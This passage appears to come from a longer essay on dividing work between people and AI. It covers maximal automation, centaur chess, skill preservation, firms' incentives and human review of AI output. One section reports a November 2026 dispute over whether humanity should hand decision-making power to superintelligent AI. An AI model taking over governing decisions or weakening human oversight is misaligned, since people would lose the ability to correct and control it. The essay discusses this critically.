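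This argument is stronger about what people will invent than about how they will use it. Autopilots have been able to fly most of a journey for decades, but airlines still carry two pilots because regulators require all competing airlines to do so. Even if AI that can do any job is inevitable, a hospital or a government can still decide which jobs to give it.

The founders' claim that full automation would be good matters more. They expect it to speed up medical research and make almost everyone richer. In *Life after work* (2025), they accept that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive, but expect people to live on investments and government payments instead. They compare this to child labour, which families could afford to give up once machines had made them richer. They calculate that if the economy grew tenfold and American tax revenue grew with it, the government could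 lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They concede that people without capital might starve, but consider this risk small in rich democracies.

Barnett and colleagues' own comparison with Qatar suggests a problem. Qatari citizens make up 6% of the workforce and live well off migrants' labour, but they also belong to the group the state chooses to provide for. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes the worry that governments and owners of capital may stop sharing wealth once they no longer need workers, who could then gain nothing by striking. Barnett and colleagues reply that rich people already fail to prevent large-scale redistribution. That is true, but it has happened in countries that depend on other people's work.

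Both essays end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize, so they are partly advertising. Neither discusses who would notice if the automated economy went wrong. Still, anyone who wants to reserve work for people has to explain to patients and customers why they should accept a worse result.

### What happened to centaur chess

For years, chess was the favourite example of people and computers doing better together. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, promoted games in which both players could consult a program. From 2005 to 2008, eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of people and machines, and the mixed teams became known as centaurs. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the first, ahead of grandmasters. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), centaurs in these events outperformed both the best people and the best programs.

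The centaurs' lead may have been smaller than the story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 centaur performances with about as many by programs playing alone in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 as the judge. Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the judge's preferred move, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors.

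The programs then improved until centaurs had little to add. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cites a tournament study by Krakowski and colleagues in which, once players used strong programs, ordinary chess skill predicted success less well and skill in choosing and tuning the programs became more important. This fits the common hope that people will move up to directing the AI when it takes over their old work.

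Chess programs took over some of that work too. The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that a centaur's human half mainly decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed. Google DeepMind has since built a system that switches between up to ten chess AIs by itself and plays better than the company's earlier program AlphaZero does alone.

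Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program, now leaves little room for players to make a difference. Edwards won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error (Edwards, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, 2023). In the next final, 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten had a winner only because one player died, and ten people shared the title (Tani, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, 2025). By August 2026, 54% of the games in the following final had ended, all in draws.

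No program plays alone in these championships, so their results can't prove that the people contribute nothing. And perfect play in chess may lead to a draw. But if human judgment still added much, players with better judgment should win more often.

In *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), avturchin posted the writer Gwern Branwen's conclusion that no useful combination of person and machine will last more than ten years, because the person soon becomes a liability. A reader objected that most human work isn't like a game with fixed rules and nothing hidden. Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess either. Both points are fair, since chess is weak evidence about nursing or law. But chess does show that a partnership that succeeds today may not succeed in ten years.

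People haven't stopped playing, though. The *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records 23% more entries for the preliminary round of the correspondence championship. These players find the game worth playing even though a machine could play it for them, whereas patients rarely value the process of diagnosis for its own sake.

### The case for stable allocation

Lost skill can be slow to rebuild, so a hospital that keeps its radiologists in practice can more easily shift work back to them from the AI. That option is valuable even if the AI looks better today, because the hospital might later learn that its test cases were too easy or that the supplier has doubled the price.

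If the division of work is fixed in advance, an engineer who knows she will release software by hand next December can train for it, and her manager can test whether she is ready. Everyone also knows who is responsible for the result, which is harder to establish if a program reassigned the task twice that afternoon. A hospital can compare its radiologists' work on the same kind of scan from year to year. If the division keeps changing, their results may fall only because they now get harder scans.

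The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that people lose bargaining power when AI that imitates them makes them easy to replace. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a person, and the trap is that people without bargaining power may also lack the political influence to change their situation. By contrast, AI that extends what people can do leaves them indispensable, so they can insist on a share of the gains. Brynjolfsson thinks companies and governments favour replacement too much, partly because the United States taxes work more heavily than capital.

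He also doubts that most of the benefit comes from automation. If someone in ancient Greece had built robots that could do all the work of the time, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and carts, but no antibiotics. Most of the improvement since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before. The example is less effective against Barnett and colleagues, who also want to automate invention, because robots that could invent might have discovered antibiotics themselves. It works better against a company that uses AI only to do its existing work with fewer people.

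*Building pro-worker AI* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. Their longer paper, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that companies will build too little of this kind of AI because of poor incentives, past investments in automation, and an ideology that favours automation. It discusses nine remedies, including changes to tax law and giving workers intellectual property rights over their expertise.

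The economist Joshua Gans objects in *wtf is pro worker ai* that after reading their paper he still doesn't know what "pro-worker AI" means. The definition doesn't settle cases where AI helps some workers at the expense of others. For example, AI that lets nurses do some of a doctor's work makes the nurses' skills more valuable and the doctor's less so. Neither essay implies that an employer should keep the division of work fixed, since AI that creates new tasks for people will change their jobs a great deal.

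Workers want something in between. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks. Workers wanted AI to automate 46% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. They also rated how much human involvement they wanted, on a scale from H1 (the AI does the task alone) to H5 (the task depends on a person throughout). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 45% of the occupations. For 47.5% of the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought the technology required.

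The survey took place in early 2025, and people who have since worked with far better agents may answer differently. It also measures what workers want, and patients and customers may want something else. Still, it gives little support to automating nothing or to automating everything possible, because workers would gladly give up many tasks but want to stay involved in others.

Customers also sometimes want a person to do the work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of a concert, where human performers are part of what the audience pays for. According to MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?*, Starbucks tried to run its shops with more machines and fewer staff but reversed course, even though making coffee seems easier to automate than performing a concert.

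Some arguments that people will keep a lasting share of the work are weaker than they look. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (Alpay, Kilictas and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical proof that work will settle into a stable division between people and machines. Its model gives each task to whoever does it better, so people keep a share only if they remain better at something. If AI becomes better at everything, the same proof leads to full automation.

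### Adapting the division to the person and the moment

A fixed division of work treats a trainee the same on her first day and five years later, unless somebody changes it. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a worker whose best choice depends on both her skill and the task. A low-skilled worker earns 10 points for doing an instructive task herself and 15 for handing it to the AI, but doing it herself also gives her a 30% chance of becoming highly skilled. On a repetitive task, she earns 9 points for doing it herself and 14 for handing it over, and doing it herself gives her only a 5% chance. Her best policy is to do the instructive task herself and give the repetitive one to the AI.

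A rule that reserves 20% of all tasks for people would miss this, since they could spend the whole 20% on repetitive work. However, the model's numbers are invented, and skill is valuable in it mostly because of new kinds of problem, where a skilled person earns 100 points and the AI earns 1. That gap already looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI has solved problems that experts had left open for decades.

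The best division also depends on how good the AI is. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who has to supervise an AI tool in time she could have spent on her own work. She produces most by ignoring a poor tool, using a better one for part of the job, and supervising a very good one all day. The right share may therefore change from one year to the next as the tool changes. But employers can review a fixed division once a year, so this alone doesn't justify reassigning tasks by the hour.

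Experimental evidence supports changing the division during the work. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had found that volunteers in a flight simulator missed failures of the automatic engine monitor. In a 1996 experiment, they had some volunteers take over the monitoring by hand for ten minutes partway through. When the automation resumed, these volunteers caught more of its failures than those who had relied on it throughout.

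The same flexibility can leave people unsure what the machine is doing. In April 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew kept trying to land and pushed the nose down, while the autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Confusion in an office does less damage, but a worker who doesn't realise that the AI has just taken over a customer's file may send the customer a letter that contradicts the AI's.

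Adaptive systems can also take practice away from people who need it, as the learning-to-defer systems would if they sent fewer cases to a doctor whose skill was slipping. The system in the 1996 experiment gave work back to people, but a manager who cares about this month's results will usually be tempted to have the AI take over whenever someone is slow. Adaptive allocation therefore needs a guaranteed minimum of practice for each person, which is a small element of stable allocation.

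### Why firms might keep people involved anyway

Employers may have their own reasons to keep people in practice. Singh and colleagues analyse this with a model in which a firm chooses how much of the work to route through a worker who is less capable than the AI. They call this share *engagement*. While the AI is working, output is

α + δ*h*(*s* − α),

where α is the AI's capability, *s* is the worker's skill, *h* is engagement from 0 to 1, and δ is how much the worker's involvement affects the result. If α is 0.9, *s* is 0.6 and δ is 0.5, full engagement lowers output from 0.9 to 0.75. The firm accepts this loss only if the worker's future skill is worth it.

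If workers can't change jobs, the firm wants their skill only as a fallback. It then involves the least skilled workers most, because in this model they learn the most from each hour and their pay rises least as they improve. The firm builds their skill only until they are good enough to step in.

If workers can leave, and standard pay scales stop firms from outbidding each other, firms can attract people by offering jobs that teach more. This matters most for workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because the labour market pays most for extra skill at the top. Giving these workers tasks the AI could do also reduces output only slightly. Mobility can therefore shift a firm's focus from its weakest workers to its strongest, leaving beginners with little practice.

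Without mobility, the fallback is needed only when the AI fails, so a more capable AI doesn't change engagement and a more reliable one reduces it. With mobility, a more capable AI increases engagement, since workers have more to learn from it, while a more reliable one can increase or reduce it. Singh and colleagues assume that people learn best from a system that usually works but sometimes leaves them to cope alone, so engagement may be highest when reliability is moderate.

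The model also gives the engagement needed just to keep a worker's skill where it is. If the AI fails with probability π, and γ and φ are the rates of skill loss and learning, this is

γ / (φπ + γ).

With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values from one of the paper's examples, the result is as follows.

| How often the AI fails | Engagement needed to preserve skill |
|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
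| 1% | 98% |

If the AI is very reliable, the firm would have to involve the worker in almost everything to preserve the worker's skill, but this is also when it has the least reason to pay for a fallback. A firm that follows its own interest will probably let the worker lose the skill.

These results depend on the model's assumption about how skill fades, which is that workers far below the AI lose skill fastest and those who match it lose none. Huang and Vishnoi assumed nearly the opposite, that people with more skill have more to lose. Nobody has yet tested whether firms switch their attention as Singh and colleagues predict. Their paper does mention that the oil company Shell requires new employees to frame a problem before they use AI on it.

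Competition can also discourage training. In one of the paper's examples, two identical firms end up with opposite policies. One trains its workers, and the other leaves the work to AI and hires some of the people its rival has trained. The second firm earns about 4% more. If this is common, voluntary training will be fragile, and a profession that wants its members to keep a skill may have to require every employer to give them practice.

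A firm that keeps people to watch the AI still has to motivate them to pay attention. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani, who led the Turkish school experiment, and Gérard Cachon identified a "human-AI contracting paradox". As AI becomes more reliable, rewarding people for vigilance becomes too expensive, so a firm may prefer a less reliable AI.

A calculation, which isn't from their paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of checking a change to a program at €10. The company can't see whether she checks, so it pays her only if the change is correct. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a reviewer who approves everything gets paid 90% of the time, and one who checks gets paid every time. Checking is worth the effort only if that extra 10% of the payment is at least €10, so the payment has to be at least €100. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the payment has to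 be at least €10,000 per change.

Paying her for each error she finds would avoid this. If one change in a thousand has an error, a reward of €10,000 per error costs the company €10 per change on average. But she might go months without finding one, and few people would stay alert for such a rare reward. The company could make the rewards smaller and more frequent by planting errors, provided she can't tell which ones are planted.

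### Completing a task and governing

In November 2026, people publicly disagreed about how far delegation should go. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person). The report also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-or-death decisions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favour of keeping people in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

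Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, is different from AI that governs society. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful because a passenger chooses where a driverless car goes, can tell whether it arrived, and can take the bus next time, whereas governing includes choosing the destination for everybody, including those who would rather go elsewhere. A car can be better than any driver at avoiding crashes, but no test shows that an AI is better at deciding how much a country should spend on pensions and how much on schools, because people disagree about what counts as better. Supporters of maximal automation can therefore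 hand over every task without handing over government. *Life after work* even depends on people continuing to govern, since it assumes that voters and governments will keep redistributing wealth.

The line between completing tasks and setting policy is less clear in practice. Suppose a benefits agency's AI decides 500,000 claims a year, and the law says that applicants must have made "reasonable efforts" to find work. Each decision completes a task. But if no official can say how the AI interprets "reasonable", its interpretation becomes a policy that nobody voted for. To limit the AI to completing tasks, people would have to set the rule in enough detail to test it, review a sample of decisions, and be able to change both the rule and the AI.

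### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will still need a human fallback. Supporters of maximal automation can propose a machine instead, such as a second AI from another company. If each AI fails on 1% of cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail on one case in 10,000. But if the second also fails on half of the cases the first fails on, both fail on one in 200. Whether a second AI is a good enough fallback therefore depends on how often the two fail on the same cases, which a company can measure. Where work can stop safely until engineers repair the AI, no fallback may be needed.

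The two sides also disagree about whether people can judge a system that is better than they are. In chess they can, because anyone can see who won without understanding the moves. A shipping company can likewise judge an AI's forecasts by waiting to see what happens. Judging by results fails when the results come decades later, or when the decision itself hides them. If a defendant is kept in jail, for example, no one learns what they would have done if released. MIT Sloan describes a model by the economist Christian Catalini in which the cost of automating work falls quickly while the cost of human checking hardly moves, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify widens. This is a reason to automate first where results are quick and clear, and to keep people closely involved elsewhere.

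No experiment can settle whether skill and agency matter apart from output. Someone may want to remain a good translator even if nobody needs another translation. That is a reason to let her translate, but not much of a reason to make a customer pay for slower work. The argument for preserving a skill is stronger when citizens need it to govern themselves, as with following a budget or judging evidence in court.

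Finally, how far a company can be left to decide what to automate depends on who is harmed when the automation fails. A company that automates its own stock control gets the savings and also bears the losses from mistakes, so others can mostly leave the choice to it. An electricity company gets the savings every day, but a blackout hurts everyone connected to the grid, so a company left to decide alone will tend to keep too little human skill in reserve.

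Three invented cases show how these points can lead to different policies.

| | Delivery routes | Power grid | Airline support desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Yesterday's routes | Operators, within minutes | Staff, within hours |
| Can people judge the AI? | Yes, by fuel and time | Not in a rare emergency | Mostly, within a day |
| Value of the skill apart from output | Little | Some | Some, since upset passengers may want a person |
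| Who pays for failure? | Mainly the company | The public | The airline and its passengers |
| Best policy | Maximal automation | Stable allocation | Adaptive allocation |

A delivery company uses AI to plan routes for 200 vans every night. If the AI is down, the drivers reuse the previous day's routes, which costs an extra €2,000 in fuel and overtime. With five such days a year, failures cost €10,000, far less than a planner's salary. The company should automate the planning completely and keep only someone who watches the totals and can switch back to the old routes.

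For the power grid, suppose operators have to restore the network by hand once in ten years. Without practice they are 20 percentage points more likely to fail, and a failure costs the public €1 billion. By the earlier test for which skills to keep, practice is worth

0.1 × 0.2 × €1 billion = €20 million a year.

If fixed shifts without AI and regular simulator exercises cost €3 million, they are well worth the money for the public. The company might still cut them because it would pay only part of the billion. A regulator should therefore set the minimum and should not lower it just because the AI performed well for a year.

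The airline's support desk has quiet weeks and then a storm that cancels 300 flights. A fixed division of work would leave either staff idle or passengers waiting all night. On quiet days, new staff could answer ordinary questions themselves, and the AI would take over each type of question once they had mastered it. During the storm, the AI would rebook passengers with simple journeys while staff helped stranded families and people missing funerals. To prevent confusion, the system would transfer a passenger only at a clear break in the conversation and show both sides who is in charge. Each staff member would handle at least 20 conversations a week without AI, which the system could postpone during a storm but never cancel.
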